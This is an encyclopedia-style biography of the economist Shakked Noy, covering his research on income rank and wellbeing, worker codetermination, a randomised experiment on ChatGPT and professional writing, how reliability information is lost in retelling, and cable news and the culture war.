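# Shakked Noy: career and research

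## Education and early research posts, 2017 to 2022

Shakked Noy is an economist from New Zealand who entered the doctoral programme in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2022. He is best known for a randomised experiment on how ChatGPT affects professional writing, which he and Whitney Zhang published in *Science* in 2023. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to receive a treatment or not, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. Noy could not do this in his earlier work on incomes, workplaces and company boards, where economists can rarely assign anything by chance. Much of the effort in that work went into finding other ways to distinguish causes from coincidences.

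### Victoria University and Motu

Noy's CV lists three degrees from Victoria University of Wellington: a Bachelor of Science in economics and mathematics in 2018, a Master of Commerce in economics in 2020, and a Bachelor of Arts with honours in philosophy in 2021. Motu, the Wellington research institute that later employed him, describes the first degree as a Bachelor of Arts in economics, mathematics and philosophy, completed in 2017.

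In 2017, Noy won university prizes in mathematics, statistics and second-year macroeconomics. The philosophy department gave him its Maurice Goldsmith Prize in 2021. He later co-wrote an essay on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

Noy first worked at Motu, an economic and public policy research institute, as a summer intern in 2017/18, and returned as a research analyst at the beginning of 2020. With Motu economist Isabelle Sin, he studied whether strong social networks help people in the labour market, using the case of Māori who live in the traditional territory (rohe) of their tribe. People usually choose their friends and neighbours, and those with good job prospects may choose others like themselves, so a correlation between contacts and jobs is weak evidence that contacts help. The Māori case is useful because people don't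 choose the tribe they are born into or where its territory lies. Noy also contributed to Motu projects on mothers' leave decisions, job displacement, housing and health, and rural jobs.

### The master's thesis: income rank and wellbeing

Noy's master's thesis, *The effects of neighbourhood and workplace income comparisons on subjective wellbeing*, became a joint paper with Sin. It is about whether people's happiness depends on what those around them earn.

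Statistics New Zealand, the national statistics office, links anonymised survey answers to tax and address records. In a draft of the paper, Noy and Sin (2020) started with 32,643 people who had rated their satisfaction with life in a national survey between 2008 and 2016. They identified everyone else in each person's suburb-sized area and, for the 13,917 who worked somewhere with at least ten coworkers, everyone else at the workplace. This let them measure the whole spread of incomes around each person, whereas most earlier studies had used only one or two summary figures.

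This mattered because people comparing themselves with others might care about the typical income nearby, how unequal incomes are, or just their place in the order. Noy and Sin measured that place as a rank from 0 to 1, the share of a person's peers who earn no more than she does. An employee who earns more than 30 of her 40 coworkers and less than the other ten has a rank of 0.75.

When Noy and Sin left rank out of the calculation, people with richer neighbours appeared slightly happier, which contradicts most of the earlier literature. Adding rank explained this. Having richer neighbours lowers a person's rank, which is associated with lower wellbeing, but richer neighbourhoods also tend to have other features associated with higher wellbeing, perhaps better amenities. Once they controlled for neighbourhood characteristics, wellbeing was still linked to rank but no longer to neighbours'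 median income.

A rise of ten percentage points in neighbourhood rank was associated with a rise in wellbeing of 0.03 standard deviations. This is a small effect, about an eighth of the gap in wellbeing between people whom physical pain does not hinder at all and people whom it hinders moderately. When the same calculation included both workplace and neighbourhood comparisons, only workplace rank clearly predicted wellbeing, although the neighbourhood estimates were too noisy to rule out an effect.

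If the unhappiness that comes from comparing incomes depends on rank, a tax that narrows the gaps between incomes cannot relieve it, because everyone stays in the same order.

Noy and Sin ran several checks on whether these results reflected the kind of people who end up in particular places. One check looked at workers who had lost a job in a mass layoff and so had less freedom to pick the next one. If self-selection produced the result, it should be weaker among these workers, but it was not. In another check, they took people who had recently moved and calculated the rank each would have held in the new place five years earlier, before arriving. If a fixed feature of the place, such as a convenient location, were responsible, this hypothetical rank should also predict wellbeing, but it did not.

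The neighbourhood result is the less certain of the two. When Noy and Sin looked only at changes in local incomes among people who had not moved for at least five years, the effect of neighbourhood rank shrank and lost statistical significance. The survey also covered each person only once, so they could not observe the same person as their rank changed. They concluded that the evidence for a causal effect was strong but not definitive. The thesis abstract was bolder and described people as caring "exclusively" about rank and comparing themselves with coworkers mainly out of a concern for fairness. When Noy and Sin (2021) published the paper in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, they had dropped "exclusively" and no longer included fairness among the central results.

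The paper won Noy two student awards from the New Zealand Association of Economists in 2021. They were the Seamus Hogan Research Prize, for the best student paper on a public policy topic, and the Jan Whitwell Prize, for the best student presentation in the category below doctoral level.

### Predoctoral work on codetermination

From 2020 to 2022 Noy was a predoctoral research assistant to Simon Jäger of MIT and Benjamin Schoefer of the University of California, Berkeley. Predoctoral assistants work full-time on professors' research, often as a step towards a doctorate, and typically clean data, write code and read through the literature. According to Motu, Noy flew to the United States in mid-2021, so he presumably did the first part of the job from New Zealand. Jäger and Schoefer made him a coauthor, whereas professors often just thank their assistants in a footnote. The data and code for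 their first paper together are in a public repository under Noy's name.

Their subject was codetermination, rules that give workers a formal say in running their firm. In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any establishment with five or more employees, and management then needs the council's agreement to install, for example, software that monitors staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, and its neutral chair has the casting vote. Codetermination can also give workers seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the top executives. Workers fill a third of these seats in German firms with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger firms, though shareholders in the larger firms can break a tie.

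The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1979 that under such rules, workers with a share of control would consume the firm's assets, investors would then stay away, and output and labour income would fall. Supporters expected a fairer balance of power, and more effort from workers who could trust management's promises. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021) compared both sets of predictions with the evidence. They first released the study as a working paper, before a journal had reviewed it, and the *ILR Review*, a labour-relations journal, published it in 2022.

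A plain comparison of firms with and without worker representatives is unreliable, since the two groups may differ in other ways. Noy and his coauthors therefore gave most weight to studies of reforms that applied to some firms but not to similar ones. Jäger, Schoefer and other coauthors had already written the two main studies of this kind. The German study used a law that ended the one-third rule for stock corporations founded after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) explain in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* that the researchers compared wages at companies founded just before and just after the cutoff. A firm's age might itself affect wages, so they used the wage gap between older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, as a benchmark. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The Finnish study made a similar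 comparison by firm size, because a reform in the early 1990s gave workers board representation only in firms with at least 150 employees.

Worker seats on the board had almost no effect on wages. They raised pay by an estimated 1.0% in Germany and 1.6% in Finland, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The German estimate is compatible with anything from a 1.9% fall to a 3.9% rise. German works councils, which have stronger powers than board representatives, are associated with slightly higher wages, but workers choose whether to form one, so it is hard to tell whether the councils cause the difference.

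In both countries, board seats for workers had zero or slightly positive effects on firms' productivity, survival and profitability, and capital intensity showed no sign of the withdrawal of investment that Jensen and Meckling had predicted. If codetermination were costly, companies would try to stay just under the size at which it applies, and researchers in Germany, Norway and Finland found no such clustering. However, workers take up their rights in only about half of the firms where they have them, and Finnish workers who had not done so most often blamed their employer's opposition, so some employers evidently do expect codetermination to be costly.

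Both board-level and workplace-level representation moderately raised Finnish workers' job satisfaction. This finding comes from one country, and the authors describe the evidence on non-financial aspects of work as sparse.

All these comparisons share a weakness that Jäger and colleagues acknowledge. If companies with worker representatives begin to pay more, others may have to match them because they compete for the same workers. A study comparing the two groups would then find no gap, even though the law had raised wages everywhere.

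For the paper's new research, they studied ten reforms in European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They compared each reforming country with a weighted average of countries that had no such reform within ten years, choosing the weights so that the two were similar before the reform in growth, wages, investment and other measures. Over the ten years after a reform, they found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of national income, productivity growth or inequality, and strikes did not become rarer.

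This makes a large economy-wide effect less likely but does not settle the question, because the estimates are imprecise, governments often passed these laws in a crisis along with other reforms, and most of the laws extended existing arrangements. The reforms in Finland in 1978 and the Netherlands in 1979 came closer to introducing codetermination from scratch, and their effects were no larger. Jäger and Schoefer still listed the aggregate effects as an open question in 2026.

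The paper's simplest explanation for why changing who governs a firm has so little effect is that existing laws give workers little power. Worker representatives nearly always hold a minority of board seats, and fewer than 5% of those in Finland thought they could affect strategy. Another explanation is that many European managers consult their staff anyway. A third possible explanation is that friendly labour relations in Germany and the Nordic countries may mute the effects, which would make the results a poor guide to the United States. Newer evidence somewhat weakens this last explanation. Jäger and Schoefer report similar results for large French firms that had to add worker directors in 2015, even though labour relations are far more hostile in France.

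### The German model, and the move to MIT

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer's second major paper together, *The German Model of Industrial Relations* (2022), describes codetermination as one of two pillars of the German system. The other is bargaining between unions and employers' associations over minimum pay and conditions for a whole industry in a region. Bargaining at that level gives individual employers less reason to fight unions and keeps disputes over pay largely outside the workplace. Only 15% of German workers belong to a union, but about 52% work in establishments covered by a collective agreement, compared with around 6% in the American private sector.

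The paper argues that this system trades off collective strength against flexibility. A German employer can avoid an agreement by leaving the employers' association, and many agreements contain "opening clauses" that let a firm negotiate terms below the common floor. Italy imposes much more uniform wages, which has reduced employment in its poorer regions, while wages in eastern Germany could adjust to lower productivity. German unemployment fell from about 10% to below 5% after the mid-2000s. But coverage has also dropped from roughly 70% of workers in the mid-1990s, inequality has grown, and the low-wage sector is now larger than the average among rich countries. The authors note that solid causal estimates are scarce, and that cuts to unemployment benefits in the early 2000s may explain part of the recovery.

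MIT accepted Noy into its doctoral programme at the beginning of 2022. Motu awarded him its 2022 Doctoral Scholarship, which goes to analysts who leave the institute for a highly rated PhD. The German paper appeared as a working paper in August 2022, and its author note listed him as a PhD student in economics at MIT.

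## The ChatGPT writing experiment with Whitney Zhang

Whitney Zhang was a fellow doctoral student in economics at MIT, where she had also earned her bachelor's degree in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after Noy arrived at MIT, and by late February 2023 he and Zhang had designed and run an experiment on it. Noy could assign the treatment in this experiment himself, which he could not do with the reforms he had studied in his earlier research on company boards.

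The post *Emergent Ventures winners, 24th cohort*, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in February 2023, lists Noy among the new recipients of grants from Emergent Ventures, a programme of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. His grant was for randomised trials of "GPTs as teaching and learning tools". GPT is the family of language models behind ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang credit the grant with supporting the writing experiment, which is about work and involves no teaching. Noy's September 2025 CV lists no teaching trial. An MIT fund also supported his side of the project, and Zhang had a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation.

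Noy and Zhang released *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* as a working paper on 10 March 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 14 July. The final version had a slightly larger sample, and some of its figures differed from those in the working paper, one of them by a lot.

### How the experiment worked

Noy and Zhang filed their plan with the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the design of a trial in advance so that they can't quietly change it to suit the results. They aimed for 600 participants and ended up with 453, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nearly all had a college degree. About 42% were managers, and the rest were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resource professionals.

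Each participant did two writing tasks from their own occupation, in random order. The tasks were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes each and included press releases, short reports and delicate emails. MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* describes one in which the participant had to plan an analysis to help a company decide which customers should get push notifications. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 in bonuses for the quality of their work.

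Everyone did the first task before hearing about using ChatGPT, so Noy and Zhang could measure how well each person wrote to begin with. They then randomly assigned half the sample to a treatment group and half to a control group. The treatment group signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and uploaded screenshots to show they had tried it. They could use it on the second task if they wanted to. The control group signed up for Overleaf, an editor for scientific documents, so that both groups had a similar amount of hassle. ChatGPT was down so often in those weeks that Noy and Zhang mostly ran the survey after 5 p.m. US Eastern time, when it was more reliable.

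Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Three of them read each piece, and their grades agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between any two graders. The survey software saved each participant's text every minute, so Noy and Zhang could see when a large block of writing appeared at once.

Only about 80% of the treatment group used ChatGPT on the second task, and 10 to 20% of the control group used it without being invited to. This reduced the difference in use between the groups, so the estimates probably understate the effect of using the tool. More people dropped out of the treatment group (11%) than the control group (6%), which could make ChatGPT look more helpful than it was if those who left were the ones who struggled with it. Noy and Zhang recalculated the main results under worst-case assumptions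 about who had left, and the results held.

### Faster work and narrower gaps

| | Working paper, March 2023 | *Science* article, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 444 | 453 |
| Less time on the second task | 10 minutes (37%) | 11 minutes (40%) |
| Higher grades | 0.45 SD | 18% |
| Link between first and second grades, without ChatGPT | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| The same link, with ChatGPT | 0.25 | 0.14 |
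| Reported submitting ChatGPT's text unedited | 68% | 33% |

The two quality figures look different because Noy and Zhang changed the unit. Both are based on the same second-task grades, which averaged about 3.8 in the control group and 4.5 in the treatment group. Participants who had done badly on the first task wrote better with ChatGPT and finished sooner. Those who had done well maintained their grades and saved about as much time.

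ChatGPT narrowed the gaps between workers' grades. In the working paper, each extra point on the first task predicted 0.491 extra points on the second in the control group and 0.248 in the treatment group. Two workers graded 6 and 3 on the first task would therefore end up about 1.5 points apart on the second without ChatGPT and about 0.7 points apart with it.

The gap halves even without ChatGPT, most likely because a single grade is partly luck. Someone who gets a 6 has often had a good day or a generous grader, and tends to score lower the next time. Offering ChatGPT accounts only for the further drop from 1.5 to 0.7.

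Noy and Zhang also wondered whether ChatGPT would especially help people who have good ideas but struggle to write them down. They found no clear sign of this. Participants whose writing was weak compared with their other skills gained about as much as everyone else.

ChatGPT increased people's enjoyment of the task by 0.5 standard deviations. They also became more worried and more excited about how AI would affect their occupations. These changes in mood had disappeared two weeks later.

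### Substitution or complementarity

A tool substitutes for effort when it does the work itself. It complements skill when the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. The difference affects wages and jobs, because an employer can do without a worker whose effort a tool replaces, while a worker whose skill it complements becomes more valuable.

In the working paper, Noy and Zhang concluded that ChatGPT mostly substituted for effort. They reasoned that if it complemented effort instead, participants might spend real time improving its text in the hope of a better grade, or their finished work might earn higher grades than the raw text. They found neither. Sixty-eight percent reported submitting the first output unedited, and participants were active for an average of only three minutes after pasting in a large block of text. Those who stayed active longer did not get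 better grades. When Noy and Zhang mixed raw ChatGPT output in with the essays, the graders rated it as highly as the treatment group's work. This held even among participants who could earn an extra $3 for a top grade.

The 68% figure is the weakest part of this evidence. In the *Science* version, Noy and Zhang report that 33% of participants said they had not edited and another 53% said they had edited before submitting. But those who edited were active for an average of just 3.3 minutes after pasting, and most of their changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. So the claim doesn't really depend on self-reports. The minute-by-minute record and the comparison with raw output support it better, although participants could have refined the text inside ChatGPT before pasting it, which the survey software would not have recorded.

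Substitution also helps explain why the gaps narrowed. If most people hand in much the same machine-written text, their grades will converge even if their abilities differ, so the narrower gaps don't necessarily mean that the weaker writers learned to write better.

The implications for employment are less clear, and Noy and Zhang changed their position on them. In the working paper, they warned that demand for workers might fall and that owners of capital might gain at workers' expense. In *Science*, they wrote that it was "not obvious" whether the results pointed to displacement, since ChatGPT replaced people's effort but also let them get through more work. They expected it to complement workers more strongly in real jobs than it had in the experiment.

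### The limits, and what participants did next

The tasks suited ChatGPT. They called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and a short prompt could describe each one completely. Participants didn't need to know about a particular company or customer, and graders didn't check facts because Noy and Zhang could not afford to have them verify open-ended research. The bonuses also rewarded people for producing good generic writing quickly. An office worker hoping for promotion may want to show effort or develop a personal style, and ChatGPT is less useful for either.

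Noy and Zhang reply to these objections that participants kept using ChatGPT in their actual jobs. Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the treatment group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%. An hour's introduction was evidently enough to change some people's habits, and Noy and Zhang inferred that only unfamiliarity was keeping many others from using ChatGPT.

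This is good evidence that people found the tool worth using, but it doesn't measure how much time they saved. Users rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 at work, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked the specific knowledge their writing required.

An experiment on individuals also can't show what happens to wages and employment once whole industries adopt a tool. Noy and Zhang thought this would depend partly on demand. If programming became much cheaper, people might buy much more of it, whereas demand for advertising may be harder to increase. It would also depend on which human skills remain scarce. A tool that only expert programmers can supervise could raise their pay. If people with basic training can supervise it just as well, far more people could compete for the work, and pay could fall even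 as each person produces more.

### Public statements and the MIT fellowship

Most of Noy's public comments on AI date from 2023. He told Forbes that he had seen ChatGPT from the start as a breakthrough that would have "some kind of labor market impact". When the *Science* article came out, he told MIT News that generative AI was certain to have a big effect on white-collar work, but that it was "still too early to tell if it will be good or bad". He also expected speed gains to be smaller in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write their own prompts.

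In the same article, Zhang called the results "pretty revolutionary, at least for certain types of work". She put more stress on policy, which she thought should depend on whether AI raised the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earned a lot. In MIT's 2025 profile *Improving the workplace of the future*, she described the study as some of the earliest evidence on how generative AI affects productivity. According to her page at Equitable Growth, an economics research organisation, the Economic Report of the President cited her work on generative AI in 2024 and 2025.

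The MIT Industrial Performance Center lists Noy as a Work of the Future Fellow focused on generative AI and gives Zhang the same title. MIT's Work of the Future Initiative set up a working group of companies, policymakers and academics to study how employers use generative AI and how it could lead to better jobs. The group planned to publish case studies and academic papers. Noy's CV mentions neither the fellowship nor any paper from it. He spoke about AI at economics conferences in 2023 and 2024, but by then he had begun to work on how people pass on information and consume news. The centre has continued to study generative AI, and *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which covered more than twenty companies, found that professional and technical workers increasingly oversee and analyse work they used to do themselves.

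### What later studies found

The 2023 results show what people could do with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Merali (2025) ran a similar experiment with 13 newer and older models in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, some with one of the models and some without.

Access to AI raised grades by 18%, the same figure as in *Science*, but the time savings did not replicate nearly as well. On average, people with AI finished less than two and a half minutes sooner, a difference that Merali could not statistically distinguish from zero. Merali's headline finding is that each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by 8%. However, that calculation treats people who had no AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so part of the 8% may just be the difference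 between having AI and not having it.

Merali's most striking result was that human editing improved the drafts of the weakest models but made those of the strongest ones worse. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7, while people who used AI averaged about 4.3, however good their model was. In 2023, by contrast, human editing had added nothing that graders could detect. Merali's participants had only a basic chatbot with limited access to other tools, so the experiment may understate what newer systems can do.

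The time savings in real jobs are much smaller than 40%. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization by Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), reports that users estimate they save about 3% of their working hours in Denmark, 3.8% in South Korea and 5.4% in the United States. These figures don't necessarily contradict the experiment, because most jobs include plenty of work that a chatbot can't speed up. If someone spends a tenth of their week on the kind of writing Noy and Zhang tested, cutting that time by 40% saves 4% of the week.

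However, the saved time has not clearly led to more output. Korean workers who saved time did not produce more on average, and they spent some of that time on leisure during working hours. Danish records show no detectable effect on earnings or hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch.

The finding that weaker workers gain more has held up better, at least on self-contained tasks. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss about a business problem. Some had help from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Everyone then answered questions about the task without AI. Among those who had used it earlier, the less educated still scored 0.20 standard deviations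 lower, so differences in underlying skills remained.

Some evidence from ordinary jobs fits the same pattern. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, found that people with twenty years' less experience saved about two percentage points more of their time. But in work that demands more judgement, AI can widen the gap between workers. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers, and a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped stronger businesses and hurt weaker ones. Merola and colleagues attribute the Kenyan result to differences in how well the entrepreneurs could adapt generic suggestions to their own business, a skill that Noy and Zhang's tasks did not require.

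## Later research on information and news media, and present position at MIT

By the end of 2023, Noy had moved from studying writing at work to studying how people pass on what they have heard. He ran a series of online experiments on word of mouth with Thomas Graeber, then at Harvard Business School, and Christopher Roth of the University of Cologne. They released the first version of the paper in January 2024 as *Lost in Transmission* (Graeber, Noy and Roth 2024). They later retitled it *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* and revised it again in 2026.

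The "4% rule", standard advice about retirement savings, illustrates what interested them. It began as a finding in a 1994 paper whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from, but people repeated the number without the warning.

### What people leave out

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) recruited 540 Americans to act as "transmitters" on Prolific, the website that Noy had used for the ChatGPT experiment. Each heard two forecasts of about a minute, one about house prices in New York and the other about revenue at Walmart. The forecasts did not name the city or the retailer, so the participants could not look anything up.

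The experiment randomly varied whether the speaker predicted a rise or a fall, and whether the speaker seemed reliable. In some recordings, the reliable speaker talked fluently, cited respectable sources and mentioned relevant credentials, while the unreliable one stumbled and admitted to having no credentials. In others, the reliable and unreliable scripts differed only in how confident the speaker claimed to be and in words such as "definitely" and "possibly".

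The transmitters then recorded voice messages passing on both forecasts. One in ten could win $20, with a better chance if their message changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original did. This gave them a reason to pass on anything that would affect how much a listener should trust the forecast.

A separate group of 1,510 listeners heard either an original recording or a transmitter's version. They gave their own forecasts before and after listening. They also estimated what the original speaker had predicted and how reliable that prediction was.

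Among people who heard the originals, a reliable speaker scored 1.18 standard deviations higher on perceived reliability than an unreliable one. Among people who heard a single retelling, the difference was only 0.12, about 90% smaller. Much less of the prediction itself was lost. The difference in beliefs between people who heard a forecast of a rise and those who heard a forecast of a fall shrank by about a third, from 1.37 to 0.88 standard deviations.

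The loss for reliability was therefore nearly three times as large in this experiment. The abstracts of *Lost in Transmission* and of the 2026 revision give a more cautious figure, "more than twice as much", which also covers experiments with other payment schemes.

| Experiment | Transmitters | Listeners | Loss of the claim | Loss of its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 540 | 1,510 | 35.5% | 90.1% |
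| Forecasts with numbers added | 181 | 834 | 12.8% | 88.8% |
| Payment for conveying all the content | 501 | 1,509 | 33.5% | 69.6% |
| Reminder on the recording page | 244 | 1,010 | 52.5% | 39.1% |

Retelling made reliable forecasts seem less reliable than they were and unreliable ones seem more reliable, but it did not make forecasts seem less trustworthy on average. People who heard the original messages changed their own forecasts about twice as much after a reliable message as after an unreliable one. Among people who heard retellings, the two kinds of message had about the same influence.

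Nearly all the retellings included the prediction, but only about a third indicated how reliable it was. Longer retellings were no more likely to do so, because people used the extra time to go through the speaker's arguments in more detail. When speakers said they were 10% or 90% confident, about half of the transmitters mentioned reliability, but listeners lost just as much of the information. The numbers had a stronger effect on people who heard the originals, so more was lost when transmitters left them out.

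### Why reliability drops out

Transmitters told Graeber and colleagues that conveying reliability would help them win the bonus about as much as conveying the prediction would, so thinking reliability unimportant probably doesn't explain why they left it out. Even when the researchers paid them explicitly and equally for conveying both, the loss was 65% for reliability and 40% for the prediction.

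The researchers also tested whether reliability is hard to put into words. They let 97 people choose whether their bonus would depend on conveying the prediction or its reliability. Sixty-two percent chose reliability, and almost everyone conveyed what they had chosen.

The transmitters had not forgotten the information about reliability, either. Several minutes later, after recording their messages, they could still tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones as accurately as listeners who had only just heard them. Graeber and colleagues attribute the loss to memory only in the sense that the information didn't come to mind while people were talking, even though they could retrieve it when asked.

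To test this, the researchers put a reminder in large red type on the recording page, telling people that their bonus depended equally on conveying the claim and its reliability. Nearly 80% of the messages then mentioned reliability, and the loss of reliability fell to 39%. But the loss of the claim rose to about 53%, possibly because talk about reliability crowded it out. The imbalance therefore disappeared partly because people became worse at conveying the forecast itself. Participants in this experiment also had to answer extra questions about what they were supposed to pass on, so the reminder may not explain all of the change.

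Everyday conversation may give people little practice at thinking about reliability. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to search 1,251 recorded British conversations and found 70,974 questions. Only 102 asked how certain or reliable the answer was, including only two of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only second-hand.

Information about reliability may also be hard to recall because of how it is worded. Phrases such as "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" sound much the same in any conversation, while an argument about building permits is distinctive. In the British recordings, expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar to each other in meaning than expressions of substantive content. The researchers call this evidence from outside the experiments suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence from the reminder experiment, in which they controlled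 what people saw.

The experiments are most informative about strangers repeating something once. Friends often know whose word to trust, and people can decline to repeat a claim they doubt, which the transmitters could not do. In December 2025, Graeber and colleagues registered another experiment, planned for 200 transmitters and 800 listeners. In it, listeners state how likely they think each of a range of outcomes is, whereas in the main experiment they gave a single forecast.

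### Poaching and mobilising

Noy's other main project since the ChatGPT experiment, *The Business of the Culture War*, is about why television news and politicians emphasise different things. He wrote it with Aakaash Rao, who was a doctoral student at Harvard and is now at Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management. Rao used it as his job market paper, the study a new economist shows possible employers as a sample of their best work.

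Noy and Rao (2026) collected televised campaign advertisements from 1960 to 2022 and national television news from 1968 to 2022, and sorted both into 88 topics. The advertisements are mostly about jobs, taxes, healthcare and the local economy. Cable news channels such as Fox News, CNN and MSNBC spend much more time on crime, race, gender, immigration and terrorism, which Noy and Rao classify as cultural issues. Readers could object that crime and immigration also affect people materially, so Noy and Rao show results for each topic separately and check their categories against groupings derived statistically from the data.

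Their explanation depends on a difference between winning votes and winning viewers. Either can be done by poaching people from a direct competitor or by mobilising people who would otherwise not vote or not watch news.

Suppose two candidates are tied at 100 votes each. If one of them mobilises a non-voter, she leads by one, 101 to 100. If she poaches one of her opponent's voters instead, she leads by two, 101 to 99, so a poached voter is worth twice as much to her as a mobilised one. Advertisers pay a television network for the size of its audience, and the network gains one viewer whether that person was watching a rival or not watching at all.

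Noy and Rao express this as *W = V − ωR*, where *V* is a competitor's own support, *R* is the support for its rivals, and ω is how much the rivals' support counts against it. ω is 0 for a network interested only in its audience and 1 for a candidate in a two-way race.

If economic issues are better for poaching and cultural issues for mobilising, candidates should talk more about economics than networks do, and less about culture. Noy and Rao estimate, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The business of the culture war* (2025), that giving news outlets the politicians' objective would close 40% of the gap in content. The other 60% must come from other differences between news and politics.

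### What viewers do when the subject changes

Researchers can rarely tell poaching from mobilising in elections, because a ballot for one candidate doesn't show whether the voter would otherwise have chosen the opponent or stayed at home. Noy and Rao could make this distinction for television viewers because they obtained second-by-second data from smart TVs and set-top boxes. The data show whether someone who leaves Fox News switches to CNN or a reality show, or turns off the set.

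Programmes that cover a lot of economics may differ from others in many ways, so Noy and Rao compared each programme with itself. One of their examples is *Hannity*, a Fox News talk show, between 8:00 and 8:15 p.m. on Thursday 13 June 2019. They allowed for how long viewers usually stay with that show in that time slot, in that month and on that day of the week, and for anything unusual about the date. They then checked whether viewers stayed longer when the segment was about culture.

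When a channel switched from culture to economics, fewer viewers left for competing news channels, but more left for entertainment or turned off the television. The second effect was larger, so cultural coverage increased the total audience.

The same reasoning helps explain why cable news devotes a larger share of its coverage to culture than the older broadcast networks, ABC, CBS and NBC. Broadcast networks air news for an hour or two a day, while cable news runs around the clock and competes with films and sport for most of that time. Noy and Rao found that cultural coverage had the greatest advantage when the least broadcast news was on, and that cable channels also covered culture most at those hours.

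The evidence about politicians is weaker. Grossmann (2025), who interviewed Noy and Rao for the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, pointed out that they had no similar data on how individuals respond to advertisements. Noy agreed that they were assuming a similar process. *Politicians, News Media, and the Culture War*, an earlier version of the project, does use election results, and reports that politicians are more likely to win when they emphasise economic issues. But candidates choose their own messages, and those who choose economics may be stronger in other respects.

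### From cable news to politics

Noy and Rao then studied whether cable news had changed what voters and politicians care about. Places where people watch a lot of Fox News differ from other places in many ways, so Noy and Rao needed something that affected viewing but had no other connection with local politics. They used channel numbers, as Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu had done. Fox News might be channel 30 in one area and channel 60 in another, and people flipping upwards through the channels are more likely to stop at a low number.

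Noy and Rao first estimated how much cable news people watched because of its channel number. They then tested whether this viewing predicted which problems people named as the country's most important in Gallup polls, and which topics candidates' advertisements covered. The method works only if the channel numbers were as good as random. If cable companies had given Fox News lower numbers where people already cared more about cultural issues, the estimates would be too high. Noy and Rao controlled for local income, unemployment, education and racial composition, which reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

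More exposure to cable news led people to give more weight to cultural issues, and local politicians ran more advertisements about them. Fox News had larger effects than MSNBC, which Rao attributes partly to its larger audience. Noy and Rao estimate that cable news accounts for about a third of the rise since 1996 in the importance that both voters and politicians give to cultural issues relative to economic ones.

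The one-third figure is less certain than the finding that cable news had some effect. It comes from scaling up differences between local areas to explain a national change, and those differences leave out any effect cable news had everywhere at once. The comparisons between firms in Noy's research on codetermination had a similar weakness.

Noy told Grossmann that nothing in the theory is specific to cable. Talk radio hosts, interest groups and pundits also benefit from a larger following, whether or not they draw it from a rival. He said it was hard to rank cable news against other causes because different measures of cultural polarisation disagree about when it began. Religious conservatives were organising in the same period, and the 1987 repeal of the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule on broadcasting, made room for partisan talk radio.

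### Grossmann's objection

Grossmann doubted that American cable news could be so important, because cultural issues had gained ground in many democracies. He argued that in countries with several parties, politicians should have less reason to concentrate on poaching rivals' voters, and more of the people and groups in politics should care about the size of their following. If so, Noy and Rao's theory would imply that cultural conflict developed earlier in those countries than in the United States.

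Rao replied that having more parties changes the value of poaching in complicated ways, because a voter who leaves a rival may go to any of several other parties. More parties therefore do not simply make mobilising more attractive. He also argued that cultural conflict began earlier in the United States and covers more issues there, such as guns and abortion, and that social media then spread it to other countries in the early 2010s.

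Noy added that parties at the edge of a political system, with competitors on only one side, do tend to emphasise cultural issues. Far-right parties campaign on immigration, and green parties on social issues and climate change. Many European countries also used to have two dominant parties, and cultural conflict grew as those systems broke up into smaller parties.

These replies make the theory compatible with what happened in Europe, but Noy and Rao have not tested them as they tested their claims about the United States. By pointing to fragmentation, Noy also concedes something to Grossmann, because if the break-up of the large parties encouraged cultural politics in Europe, changes in the media are only part of the explanation there. Rao mentioned that countries with more government support for media have had smaller increases in hostility between parties, but said this was not "smoking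 gun evidence".

In the interview, Noy questioned whether cable channels benefit the public by giving viewers what they want. He argued that people might make different choices on reflection, and that a politics dominated by cultural conflict makes it harder to pass good laws. He also suggested that inflammatory coverage might engage people briefly and then exhaust them, which would help explain why trust in institutions has fallen so much.

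Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2026) draw on the project in *Multidimensional Signaling and the Rise of Cultural Politics* and thank Noy and Rao for supplying a figure. Noy and Rao are also studying why social media seems to make people unhappy.

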